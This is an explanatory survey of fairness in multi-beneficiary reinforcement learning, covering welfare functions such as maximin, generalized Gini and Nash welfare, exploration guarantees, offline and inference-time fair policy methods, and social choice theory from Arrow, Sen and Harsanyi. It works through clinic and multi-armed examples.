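Cousins and colleagues use three tiny problems, each with two beneficiaries and maximin as the welfare function, to show that some practices from ordinary reinforcement learning no longer work.

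The first example has a single state and two arms. Arm 1 gives rewards of (1, 0) and arm 2 gives (0, 1). With γ = 0.9, the arms' discounted frequencies sum to 10, and each beneficiary's value equals the frequency of its own arm, so the highest possible minimum is 5. Tossing a fair coin at every step achieves this, and is the only optimal *stationary* policy, meaning one whose probabilities depend only on the current state. Ordinary reinforcement learning always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but here always choosing the same arm gives one beneficiary nothing. Strict alternation, which requires memory, does slightly worse than the coin toss because the beneficiary who goes second gets about 4.74.

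*Policy iteration*, a standard planning method, fails on this problem. It computes the value of the current policy, finds the best choice today assuming that policy resumes tomorrow, and adopts that choice as the new policy. Suppose the current policy always pulls arm 1. The first beneficiary will then receive 9 from tomorrow onwards and the second will receive nothing, so the best choice today is arm 2 with certainty. The new policy therefore always pulls arm 2, which is just as unequal, and the next round switches back to arm 1. If γ is at least 1/2, starting from either arm leads to endless switching. If γ is below 1/2, the overcorrections shrink. With γ = 0.4, the probability of arm 1 goes from 1 to 0.17 to 0.72 and eventually converges to 0.5.

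The second problem adds an arm with rewards (2/3, 2/3). Always pulling this arm is the best policy, because it gives each beneficiary 6.67 instead of 5, although neither would choose it for itself. A designer might let the beneficiaries take turns steering exploration by their own rewards, using well-tested methods. But each would soon stop choosing an arm that gives it 2/3 when another gives it 1, so the learner might never collect enough data on the compromise. The same difficulty arises under the utilitarian sum, because any third arm that beats the coin for both beneficiaries has a total reward above 1 and is therefore also the best arm for the sum.

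In the third problem, the system may begin in a state that pays the first beneficiary a head start of h, and then moves permanently to the two original arms. If q is the probability of pulling arm 1 from then on, the values are

$$V_1 = h + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, q, \qquad V_2 = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(1-q)$$

Setting them equal gives q = 1/2 − h(1 − γ)/(2γ). With γ = 0.9 and h = 3, the best policy pulls arm 1 a third of the time, and both beneficiaries end up with 6. If h is 9 or more, the best policy always pulls arm 2, though above 9 even this can't make the two equal. If the second beneficiary has the head start of 3 instead, the best q is 2/3, and if neither has one, it is 1/2. The best behaviour in the same state thus depends on where the system began, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a single policy can be optimal from every start.

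### Judging whole policies

Suppose an auditor sees the learner pull arm 1. A perfectly fair policy pulls it half the time, and a policy that ignores the second beneficiary pulls it every time, so the observation says very little about which policy is running. Even a long record may not settle the matter if the auditor doesn't know about the head start. Learning theory usually counts a learner's mistakes, or adds up its *regret*, the reward it loses by not acting optimally. Cousins and colleagues argue that neither measure works step by step here, because a single action is not fair or unfair by itself. (Mandal and Gan have proved regret bounds for welfare objectives by scoring one whole policy per episode.)

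It is also unclear which starting state a learner should use as it goes along. If it replans at every step in the third problem, its plan no longer accounts for the head start and it tosses a fair coin, which gives values of 7.5 and 4.5. If it keeps its original plan forever, it continues to favour the second beneficiary long after the head start has stopped mattering.

Cousins and colleagues therefore ask for a different guarantee. At each step, the learner must either take an exploratory action or output a complete policy. With high probability, the number of exploratory actions stays below a fixed bound, and every policy the learner outputs comes within ε of the best possible welfare from the current state. This holds even if an adversary changes the welfare function at any step and, after the learner outputs a policy, moves the system to any state. For example, a regulator could revise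 the Gini weights halfway through and the guarantee would still hold.

Their algorithm, *E4* (Equitable Explicit Explore Exploit), adapts an older method called E3 and sorts states into three sets:

1. A state is unknown until the learner has tried every action there a set number of times. In an unknown state, the learner takes the action it has tried least.
2. A known state is "outer" if the learner has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown state within a fixed number of steps. From there it tries to do so.
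3. All other known states are "inner". In these, the learner solves the convex programme for the model it has estimated, and outputs the resulting policy.

The policy in the third case is safe to output because the system is unlikely to soon reach states where the model is wrong. The bound on exploration grows with the square of the number of states and, apart from logarithmic factors, with the cube of 1/ε, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by about eight. Adding beneficiaries increases the bound only slightly, since it grows with the logarithm of their number. But the proof needs a welfare function with a bounded slope, which excludes Nash welfare because the g-th root of the product rises arbitrarily steeply when somebody has almost nothing.

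This guarantee does not protect the people whom the system affects while it explores. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that a learner starting from scratch will probably take many poor actions. Some medical applications instead start from an existing policy and accept only changes that do not reduce performance. This is safer, but it judges changes against the existing policy, which is a strange choice if that policy is what seemed unfair.

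### Training with weights that move

The convex programme has a variable for every state and action, which is far too many in realistic problems. Ten taxis in five zones can be arranged in 9,765,625 ways. If the drivers are interchangeable, only the number of taxis in each zone matters, which leaves 1,001 arrangements. Tu and colleagues use this simplification in a model calibrated to New York taxi records. Their neural network outputs how many drivers should take each action, and the actions are then assigned to drivers at random so that no individual is systematically favoured.

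Where beneficiaries differ, most researchers train a neural network to approximate the best policy directly. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer began this line of work in *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning with Average and Discounted Rewards* (2020), which adapted standard deep-learning algorithms to generalized Gini welfare. If θ stands for the network's parameters, the chain rule gives the direction in which welfare rises fastest:

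$$\nabla_\theta W(V) = \sum_i \frac{\partial W}{\partial V_i}\, \nabla_\theta V_i$$

The training signal for a welfare function is the same as for a weighted sum of rewards, except that the weights depend on the beneficiaries' current values. Under Gini welfare, the weights are reassigned whenever the ranking of beneficiaries changes. Under the logarithm of Nash welfare, each beneficiary's weight is 1 divided by its current value.

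Fixing the weights in a weighted sum, even at the right values, may not identify the policy that maximises welfare. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) show this in *FairDICE* with a two-action example. One action gives rewards of (1, 4) and the other gives (3, 1). Nash welfare is highest when the policy takes the first action with probability 7/12, which gives (1.83, 2.75). The weights at that point are 0.545 and 0.364. With those weights fixed, each action scores exactly 2, so every policy is optimal, including the two that never randomise and have lower Nash welfare.

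FairDICE learns from a fixed set of past decisions without exploring, which would suit a hospital that has records but can't experiment on patients. It solves the convex programme with a penalty for straying too far from the behaviour in the data, because its estimates would be unreliable far from that behaviour. The penalty also breaks ties like the one above. A designer who used fixed weights would still have to find them, whereas FairDICE learns them during training.

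Kim and colleagues tested FairDICE in a small maze with three goals, each counting as a separate beneficiary, using 300 recorded journeys by an agent that moved at random. A policy trained on the sum headed mostly for the nearest goal and scored 0.086 in total. The policy trained on Nash welfare scored 0.082, about 5 per cent less, but visited the goals almost equally. On *Jain's index*, which is 1 for perfect equality and 1/3 when one of three beneficiaries gets everything, the Nash policy scored 0.996 and the sum policy 0.500. On simulated robots, FairDICE matched or beat the Nash welfare of rival methods, even after Kim and colleagues tried many fixed weightings for each rival. But the beneficiaries in the robot experiment were properties such as speed and energy use, so it tests the optimisation more than fairness to anybody. The method also depends on the quality of the data and on how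 heavily the designer sets the penalty.

### What Gini training costs, and a cheaper substitute

In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) directly compare training on the sum with training on Gini welfare by the 2020 method, using three common algorithms. PPO and A2C adjust the policy's probabilities directly, while DQN estimates the value of each action and takes the best. In one task the agent gathers three kinds of resource in a maze of four rooms, and in the other it harvests four crops that regrow at different speeds. Each cell below gives the total reward, with the reward from the resource or crop that yielded least in brackets, averaged over ten training runs for the maze and five for the harvest.

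| Task and algorithm | Trained on the sum | Trained on Gini welfare | Adjusted at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, PPO | 290.0 (0.03) | 280.1 (57.05) | 296.5 (0.22) |
| Four rooms, A2C | 281.2 (0.18) | 257.2 (2.79) | 269.2 (0.33) |
| Four rooms, DQN | 286.4 (0.31) | 285.8 (0.24) | 287.4 (0.25) |
| Harvest, PPO | 700.3 (0.01) | 483.1 (52.12) | 804.1 (0.03) |
| Harvest, A2C | 599.8 (0.01) | 613.5 (0.00) | 695.0 (0.02) |
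| Harvest, DQN | 529.9 (0.09) | 618.9 (0.05) | 638.9 (0.22) |

With PPO, Gini training clearly worked. It reduced the total by 3 per cent in the maze and 31 per cent in the harvest, but in both tasks it raised the worst-served objective from practically nothing to more than 50. With the other two algorithms it did little or nothing for the worst-served objective. Even the 2.79 for A2C has a standard deviation of 10.74, so most runs probably stayed near zero. Too little exploration may partly explain this, as in the problem with the compromise arm. A large weight on a neglected crop has no effect on training if the agent hardly ever harvests that crop.

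The last column shows what Siddique and colleagues propose as an alternative to retraining. They leave a policy trained on the sum as it is and train a second, smaller network on records of its behaviour. This network estimates how much each action would add to Gini welfare, given the rewards so far. At deployment, the system multiplies the original probability of each action by a factor that rises with that estimate:

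$$\pi'(a \mid s, R) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\lambda\, Q(s, R, a)\right)$$

R is the list of rewards so far, Q is the estimate and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. If two beneficiaries have 10 and 2, the adjustment favours an action that helps the second, and if the amounts are reversed, it favours one that helps the first. The estimate is of the expected welfare of final totals, although the stated goal is the welfare of expected totals.

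The adjustment raised the total in five of the six comparisons, and Siddique and colleagues describe the results as both fair and efficient. Their evidence for fairness is the coefficient of variation, which fell in every comparison. In the harvest with PPO it fell from 1.00 to 0.88 because the agent began to collect a little more of a second or third crop. But the worst-served crop still got 0.03, and a single crop supplied 724 of the total of 804, so there was almost no improvement by the maximin standard. The higher totals also do not show that fairness can be increased without lowering the best achievable total. If the original agents had maximised the sum, the adjustment could not have raised it, so they must have stopped short of the best policy.

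The formula limits what an adjustment can do, because an action with zero probability stays at zero and one with a tiny probability needs a very large factor to become likely. The method did better in a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, where the adjusted agents produced the most balanced populations and the highest minimum, ahead of agents trained on Gini welfare from the start. That task has only two beneficiaries, and the worse-off species may have been easier to help than a crop the agent never visited.

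### Learning a set of fair policies

All of these methods need a welfare function before training starts. If the people choosing it have not agreed on one, a system can instead learn several policies and let them choose between those afterwards. The full Pareto front is usually too large to choose from. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example in which ten successive choices between two actions produce 1,024 different profiles, from (0, 1023) to (1023, 0), none of which is a Pareto improvement on another.

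They narrow the choice with *Lorenz dominance*, a test economists use to compare income distributions. It compares the running sums L₁, L₂, …, L_g from the linear programme, which are the lowest value, the sum of the two lowest, and so on up to the total. One profile Lorenz-dominates another if none of its running sums is lower and at least one is higher. All 1,024 profiles have the same total, so only the two that share it most evenly, (511, 512) and (512, 511), are undominated.

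The test is much less decisive when totals differ. At the clinic, the running sums are (1, 11, 21) for A, (6, 12, 18) for B, (4, 11, 20) for C and (3, 6, 9) for D. B and C both dominate D, but none of A, B and C dominates another. Generalized Gini welfare is a weighted sum of these running sums, so one profile dominates another only when no set of Gini weights would reverse their ranking, and different weights had already put each of A, B and C first. Michailidis and colleagues point out that (3, 4) does not dominate (8, 0), whose total is one point higher. The "fairness guarantees" in their title therefore allow a policy that leaves someone with nothing. To steer training away from such profiles, they also try scoring each result by its distance from a balanced target.

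Their network takes a desired profile as part of its input and learns by imitating the journeys recorded so far that are closest to the undominated ones. They tested it on planning a new public transport line in Xi'an or Amsterdam. They divided each city's districts into between two and ten groups by house price, and rewarded the system for the share of each group's travel demand that the line would serve, so the beneficiaries here are groups of people. Over five runs in Xi'an, the method scored higher on *Sen welfare*, the total multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, than a similar method that aims at the whole Pareto front, for every number of groups. With ten groups, the Pareto method ended up with more than 60 policies and the basic Lorenz method with fewer than ten.

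With few groups, the rival method covered a wider range of trade-offs, as one would expect. Michailidis and colleagues also provide a setting that relaxes the Lorenz test towards a weaker comparison of sorted values. The strictest version had the highest Sen welfare but offered the narrowest range of trade-offs, so the loss they measure from fairness is a loss of choice. Sen welfare combines total reward with equality, so it does not show how much less total reward the fairer lines produced.

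*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* also uses Gini welfare but does not fix the weights in advance. A single network takes the weights as an extra input and trains on many random values, so that a user can set them later. The paper compares a basic version, one that also remembers past rewards, and one that both remembers past rewards and randomises. It tests them on the otter and abalone problem, a grid with gold, gems and stones, and an online shop that advertises seven products. Over five runs of each, all three versions had higher Gini welfare than methods that ignore fairness. The randomising version generally did best, which fits the example of the fair coin. The advantage of memory is harder to explain, because some stationary policy always maximises the welfare of expected totals if it may randomise and can depend on the starting state.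 Perhaps memory compensates for a learner's lack of randomisation.

Fairness does not seem to have reduced the randomising version's total. On the grid it collected the resources less evenly than the other two versions, which the paper attributes partly to its larger total. It also covered a range of trade-offs there about 40 per cent wider than any rival's, on the paper's measure. In the shop its lead was under 1 per cent, far smaller than the variation between runs.

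## Comparing one person's reward with another's

All the methods so far treat a reward of 1 for one beneficiary as equal to a reward of 1 for another. That seemed harmless at the clinic, where every neighbourhood earns 1 for a good day and 0 for a bad one. But the designer could have scored the days differently. Suppose the third neighbourhood's records use a ten-point scale, so that a good day there counts as 10. Or suppose the first neighbourhood's records give 2 for a good day and 1 for a bad one. With γ = 0.9, an extra 1 every day adds 10 to each of its values. Neither change affects a single patient, and every neighbourhood still ranks the four policies as before, but the welfare functions may choose differently:

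| Scoring | A | B | C | D | Sum picks | Maximin picks | Nash picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (10, 10, 1) | (6, 6, 6) | (9, 7, 4) | (3, 3, 3) | A | B | C |
| Third × 10 | (10, 10, 10) | (6, 6, 60) | (9, 7, 40) | (3, 3, 30) | B | A | C |
| First + 10 | (20, 10, 1) | (16, 6, 6) | (19, 7, 4) | (13, 3, 3) | A | B | B |
| Third + 10 | (10, 10, 11) | (6, 6, 16) | (9, 7, 14) | (3, 3, 13) | A | A | A |

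Multiplying the third neighbourhood's rewards by ten makes the sum pick B instead of A, and maximin pick A instead of B. The sum changes because the third neighbourhood's gain from replacing A with B rises from 5 points to 50, while the others still lose 8. Maximin changes because the third neighbourhood no longer looks badly off under A. Nash welfare still picks C because the product of the rewards grows tenfold for every option.

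Adding a constant doesn't change the ranking by sum, since all four totals rise equally, but it can change the ranking by Nash welfare, which depends on proportional changes. When B replaces C, the first neighbourhood drops from 9 to 6, a loss of a third. On the shifted scale it drops from 19 to 16, a loss of less than a sixth, and B's product now exceeds C's by 576 to 532. Nash welfare therefore needs a meaningful zero. The product comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, where zero is what each side gets if they fail to agree. If D is the clinic's present policy and the neighbourhoods count only their gains over it, B scores 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and C scores 6 × 4 × 1 = 24, so B again ranks above C.

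### What a ranking may use

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen turned this kind of test into a general framework. The designer first decides which changes of scale preserve the real information, and the welfare function must rank the policies the same way before and after any such change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the main cases. The table below adds generalized Gini and Nash welfare, which pass the tests shown as long as values are positive.

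| What the numbers mean | Changes that must not matter | Rules that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Levels compare across people | The same increasing transformation for everybody | Maximin, leximin |
| Differences compare across people | A common multiplier, and a separate constant for each person | Sum |
| Levels and differences both compare | A common multiplier and a common constant | Those above, generalized Gini |
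| Levels, differences and ratios all compare | A common multiplier | Those above, power means |
| Only ratios within one person's life | A separate multiplier for each person | Nash welfare |

For example, if we take the square root of all twelve values in the clinic's original table, B is still the best option under maximin, but the option with the highest sum changes from A to C. Anyone who thinks the values show only who is better off than whom therefore has no reason to trust the sum.

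Richer information permits more rules, but the choice can still be narrow. A 1978 theorem by Deschamps and Gevers covers the case where levels and differences can be compared between people but ratios cannot. It assumes some mild conditions and a stronger one, separability, which requires that people who are indifferent between all the policies not affect the ranking. Only leximin and the sum satisfy these conditions, apart from variations in how the sum breaks ties. Generalized Gini welfare fails separability because an indifferent person's level can change someone else's rank, and therefore their weight. Roberts (2006) objects in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even when levels and differences are comparable, the available rules must ignore a range of distributional issues.

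Nebel finds the framework very restrictive even when ratios can also be compared. A designer might want to give extra weight only to neighbourhoods below 5. This rule fails the test because doubling every number would raise some of those neighbourhoods above the threshold. The test seems too strict for the clinic, where 5 means good service every other day and anyone who doubled the numbers would surely move the threshold to 10.

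### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 concerns what happens when no comparisons between people are available. Arrow accepted the view, common among economists in the 1940s, that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", and asked how to combine people's rankings of the options into one social ranking. He set five conditions:

1. The method works for any rankings that people might have.
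2. The result is a complete and consistent ranking.
3. If everybody prefers x to y, then x ranks above y.
4. The social ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
5. There is no dictator, whose preference always prevails.

With three or more options, no method meets all five conditions. An example with three neighbourhoods and three policies shows why. Suppose the second and third neighbourhoods always prevail when they agree. Let the first rank the policies z, x, y from best to worst, the second x, y, z, and the third y, z, x. The second and third both prefer y to z, so y ranks above z. If y also ranks above x, the third neighbourhood has prevailed alone, since the others prefer x to y. If it does not, x ranks at least as high as y and therefore above z, although only the second neighbourhood prefers x to z. Either way, one neighbourhood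 has overruled two. By independence, it must do so whenever opinion on those two policies divides in the same way. A similar argument extends its power to every other pair of policies, which makes it a dictator. The initial assumption is justified because all three neighbourhoods prevail when they agree, by the third condition, and splitting them in the same way shows that either the second and third together or the first alone must prevail, and in the latter case the first is already a dictator.

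With comparable numbers, a method could settle such disputes by comparing how much each person would lose, or by identifying who would end up worst off. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) stresses that measuring each person's welfare more finely does not help if the scales remain separate. Comparing welfare levels between people is enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion, even without measuring any differences in welfare. Blackorby and Bossert likewise consider richer information about well-being the most promising way to avoid it.

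The comparisons need not be exact. In Sen's example, Nero's enjoyment of the burning of Rome was smaller than the other Romans' combined loss, even if nobody can compare the two precisely. At the clinic, suppose a point for the third neighbourhood is worth k points for either of the others. The sum is then highest for A if k is below 4/3, for C if k is between 4/3 and 2, and for B if k is above 2. A designer who is sure only that k is between 3 and 30 can still choose B.

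Designers usually put people's rewards on a common scale by choosing what to count. Chen and Hooker note that utility may stand for the quantity of a resource, money, or, in medicine, quality-adjusted life years. A common unit lets designers add and compare rewards, but it doesn't settle whether a year or a dollar matters equally to everyone, or whether welfare should be measured by resources at all.

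### Four axioms and Nash welfare

Nash welfare avoids the need for a common unit, and Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue for it on axiomatic grounds. Their system acts in episodes of H steps, with undiscounted rewards between 0 and 1 for each of n people. They propose four axioms for any measure W of a policy's fairness. The first two are the Pareto axiom and anonymity, and the other two are:

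- *Continuity*: if a policy ranks between two others, some blend of those two (an average of their occupancy measures) is exactly as good as it.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality*: the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between the values that each person gets from them.

In symbols, the last axiom says that if

$$\frac{V^{\pi_1}(r_i)}{V^{\pi_2}(r_i)} = \frac{V^{\tilde\pi_1}(\tilde r_i)}{V^{\tilde\pi_2}(\tilde r_i)} \quad \text{for every person } i$$

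then W must rank π₁ against π₂ under the rewards r just as it ranks π̃₁ against π̃₂ under the rewards r̃. Mandal and Gan prove that if every state offers at least four actions, any W that satisfies the four axioms ranks policies by the product of values. Maximin and generalized Gini welfare both fail independence.

A two-person example shows why the result holds. The profiles (2, 6) and (3, 4) have the same product. Doubling the first person's rewards gives (4, 6) and (6, 4). The ratio between each person's two rewards is unchanged, so the ranking of the profiles must be unchanged too. The new profiles differ only in which person gets which reward, so they are equally good by anonymity. The original profiles must therefore be equally good. The same argument works for any two profiles with equal products.

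The general proof adapts a 1979 argument by Kaneko and Nakamura:

1. Given two lists of positive numbers, x and y, construct a problem in which one action always pays x and another always pays y. Say that x ranks above y if W prefers the first action. Independence guarantees that the details of the construction don't matter.
2. For each list x, find a list that gives everybody the same amount, F(x), and is exactly as good as x. Continuity ensures that one exists.
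3. Multiplying each person's entries in both x and y by a factor of that person's own leaves all the ratios unchanged, so it cannot alter the order. By a lemma of Osborne's, F must then rank lists by a product in which each person's value has some fixed exponent.
4. Anonymity makes the exponents equal. Independence then carries the result over from these simple problems to all policies.

Mandal and Gan also prove that the best policy by Nash welfare gives each person at least 1/n of what that person would get from the maximin policy. At the Nash optimum, moving a little towards any other policy cannot raise the logarithm of the product. Written out, this means

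$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{V_i^{\text{other}}}{V_i^{\text{Nash}}} \le n$$

No term is negative, so none can exceed n. The "other" policy can be any policy, including each person's own favourite, so the guarantee covers more than the comparison with maximin. It depends on being able to blend policies, and it weakens as n grows. With a hundred people, it guarantees each person only 1 per cent of their best possible value.

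### Where one person needs more

The fourth axiom shares a name with Arrow's independence condition but is much stronger. Maximin and the sum both satisfy Arrow's version once it is restated for comparable values, since both rank two policies using only people's values under those policies. They fail Mandal and Gan's version because it also requires that the scale of each person's values not affect the ranking. The uniqueness theorem is therefore convincing only to the extent that ignoring scale is justified.

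That case is good when the scales are accidental, as with the clinic's ten-point records. It also removes any advantage from exaggeration, because a neighbourhood that multiplies all its reported rewards by ten gains nothing. But a difference in scale can also be real. Suppose two patients share ten hours of a nurse's time, and an hour does the second patient four times as much good as the first. The rules divide the hours as follows:

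| Rule | Hours for first patient | Hours for second patient | Resulting values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 10 | (0, 40) |
| Maximin | 8 | 2 | (8, 8) |
| Nash welfare | 5 | 5 | (5, 20) |

Nash welfare would divide the time equally whether the factor was 1, 4 or 40. If the first patient gains less from each hour because of a severe disability, maximin gives that patient more time, the sum gives them less, and Nash welfare gives both patients the same. An equal division may be defensible, but it is a substantive view about need, and it seems odd to derive it from an axiom about irrelevant alternatives.

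This is in some tension with Mandal and Gan's opening example, vaccine distribution, where they say the utilities of vulnerable people should have priority. Multiplying those people's rewards to reflect their need would not change the Nash policy. A designer could instead raise a vulnerable person's value to a higher power in the product. If the first patient's exponent were 2, that patient would get two thirds of the nurse's time. However, this gives up anonymity, and choosing the exponent is itself a comparison between people.

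### Reading the regret bounds

Mandal and Gan also study how quickly a system can learn a fair policy when it does not know the transition probabilities. Before each episode, their algorithm considers every model that is compatible with the data so far. It then follows the policy that achieves the highest welfare in the most favourable of those models. If the optimism was misplaced, the episode provides data that corrects it. With S states and K actions, and ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret in welfare over T episodes is at most of the order of

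$$H^2 S\sqrt{KT} \ \text{ for maximin and Gini welfare}, \qquad n H^{n+1} S\sqrt{KT} \ \text{ for Nash welfare}$$

Every algorithm provably has a worst-case regret for Nash welfare of at least about n(H/2)ⁿ√(SKT). With ten steps per episode, going from three people to ten multiplies the upper bound on regret by more than thirty million, so Nash welfare seems impractical for large groups.

Much of that growth comes from the units. Mandal and Gan point out that each person's value can be as high as H, so the product of n values can reach Hⁿ. With ten steps, the maximum product is 1,000 for three people and ten billion for ten. Dividing the upper bound by Hⁿ leaves nHS√(KT), which grows only in proportion to the number of people. Much of the lower bound's growth also comes from the units, since the best achievable product in the example used to prove it is roughly (H/2)ⁿ.

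Taking the n-th root of the product puts Nash welfare back on the scale of one person's value, but learning remains hard. Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, study this version in a problem with a single state. Earlier algorithms had achieved regret that grows with √T for the plain product. For the root, Zhang and colleagues prove that regret must grow with T to the power (n − 1)/n in the worst case, and give an algorithm that matches this rate. Halving the average regret per round then takes 2ⁿ times as many rounds, or 1,024 times as many for ten people, whereas √T growth requires only four times as many. The cause is again the steepness of the root near zero. The profile (1, 1, 0) scores 0 and (1, 1, 0.001) scores 0.1, so a tiny error in estimating the value of a person who gets almost nothing causes a large error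 in estimating welfare. The problem should be much milder if everybody is reasonably well served.

### Using rankings in place of rewards

The choice of scale is hardest to defend when a system has to infer people's rewards from their behaviour, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. If all of a person's rewards were multiplied by ten, or increased by 3, the person would still act the same way, so the system cannot learn the scale or the zero point from behaviour. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) conclude that the method of combining people's interests should not depend on either.

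One simple remedy is to rescale each person's values so that their worst available policy gets 0 and their best gets 1. At the clinic, C's values become (0.86, 0.57, 0.60), and C is best under the sum, maximin and Nash welfare. But the scale depends on which policies are available. If the clinic deletes D, which nobody would choose, A has the highest sum instead. Rescaling also implicitly compares people, because it treats the distance between best and worst as equally important for everyone.

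Voting rules use only rankings. In the *Borda count*, each neighbourhood gives 3 points to its favourite of the four policies, 2 to the next, 1 to the third and none to the last. A and C tie with 6 points each, ahead of B with 5. If the third neighbourhood moved D below A into last place, A would get one more point and win, although no neighbourhood had changed how it ranks A against C. The Borda count thus violates Arrow's independence condition, as nearly all familiar voting rules do.

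A learning system has infinitely many policies, so a policy can't be ranked by counting those below it. Alamdari and colleagues use volume instead. The occupancy measures of all policies form a solid with flat faces, called a *polytope*. A policy's rank for one person is the share of the polytope's volume taken up by policies that the person likes no better, which is also the chance that a policy drawn at random from the polytope would be no improvement for that person. Multiplying the person's rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the rank.

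This lets them adapt several rules from voting theory. Under the *proportional veto core*, a group can veto the same share of policies as its share of the people. For example, a group of 60 per cent can reject a policy if all its members prefer the same 40 per cent of policies to it. At least one policy always passes, up to a small margin of error. To find one, each of the n people in turn strikes out roughly 1/n of the original volume of policies, starting with those they like least. Any policy left at the end passes.

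*Quantile fairness* requires everyone to consider the chosen policy at least as good as some fraction q of all policies. A policy with q of at least 1/e, about 37 per cent, always exists, however many people there are. The proof uses the polytope's centre of mass, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. The policy at that point is a poor choice in practice because it ignores everyone's preferences, so the algorithm searches for the policy with the highest possible q. For each value of q it tries, it solves a linear programme to check whether some policy satisfies everyone.

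They also adapt the Borda count, which adds up the ranks people give each policy, and approval voting, in which people approve of any policy they rank above a set threshold. Finding the policy with the most approvals is easy if the threshold is below 1/e, because some policy then has everyone's approval, but it is computationally intractable in general if the threshold is above 7/8.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. People lose reward when incidents occur at the warehouses they care about, and the experimenters multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor. The table gives averages over ten simulations, with each person's result rescaled so that 0 is the worst policy and 1 is the best. The Nash figure is the n-th root of the product of the n people's results.

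| Rule | Gini coefficient, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini coefficient, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Leximin | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Highest quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The rules based on ranks clearly did better, but the test favoured them because the sum and leximin used the randomly inflated penalties, and the scoring then removed the inflation. If the penalties had reflected how much people really stood to lose, that scoring would have hidden important differences between people. The experiment also did not test the sum, leximin or Nash welfare on rescaled values, so it does not show that ranks work better than rescaling.

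Measuring by volume also makes the result depend on how the actions are listed. In the problem with two arms, where arm 1 rewards only the first person and arm 2 only the second, the highest-quantile rule pulls each arm half the time. If the designer lists arm 2 twice, as two separate actions with identical effects, the polytope changes from a line to a triangle, and policies that favour arm 2 fill more of it. If q is the probability of pulling arm 1, the policy's rank is now 1 − (1 − q)² for the first person and (1 − q)² for the second. The rule chooses the point where these are equal, at q ≈ 0.29, so the second person gets 71 per cent of the pulls, whereas maximising Nash welfare would still divide them equally.

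## Fair chances and fair results

Two people can have equal values under a policy and still end up far apart, because a value averages over everything that might happen. Write Gᵢ for beneficiary i's *return*, the discounted total reward that i actually collects in one run. The value Vᵢ is the expectation of Gᵢ. A designer can apply a welfare function either after taking expectations or before:

$$W_{\text{ex ante}} = W\big(\mathbb{E}[G_1], \dots, \mathbb{E}[G_g]\big), \qquad W_{\text{ex post}} = \mathbb{E}\big[W(G_1, \dots, G_g)\big]$$

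*Ex ante* fairness concerns people's prospects, and *ex post* fairness concerns their results. An *ex ante* evaluation takes each person's expected utility and then combines these across people, while an *ex post* evaluation combines people's utilities in each possible outcome and then takes the expectation. Both give the same value when welfare is the sum of utilities, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. When the welfare function favours equality, they can rank two policies in opposite orders.

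Suppose the clinic has one dose of a drug, and each of two patients would gain 1 from it. The clinic could hand the dose to the first patient (H), toss a coin for it (L), or split it so that each patient gains 0.4 (S). It could also give both patients an untested batch that will work for both or for neither, with equal chance (M).

| Option | Possible results | Expected profile | Sum | Ex ante maximin | Ex post maximin |
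|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| L | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| M | (1, 1) or (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Ex ante maximin gives L and M the same score, although L always leaves somebody with nothing and M always leaves the patients equal. Ex post maximin ranks M above L. It also ranks S above L, which reverses the ex ante order. But it scores L no higher than H, so the coin toss adds nothing to L's score.

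### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

A theorem from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, implies that an egalitarian cannot avoid choosing between the two approaches. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it with three premises about lotteries:

1. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
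2. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person obeys the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is the *ex ante Pareto* principle.)

The axioms require a ranking to be complete, consistent and free of sudden jumps. They also include *independence*: if p is better than q, then a 30 per cent chance of p is better than a 30 per cent chance of q, provided that the other 70 per cent brings the same thing in both cases. Anyone whose ranking meets these conditions ranks lotteries as if by giving each outcome a number, its utility, and comparing the averages. Harsanyi's conclusion is that the overall ranking follows the expected sum of people's utilities:

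$$U(p) = \sum_i \sum_x p(x)\, u_i(x)$$

Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x, and uᵢ(x) is its utility for person i, on a suitably chosen scale. The choice of scales determines how much each person counts, so the theorem does not settle how to compare one person's reward with another's.

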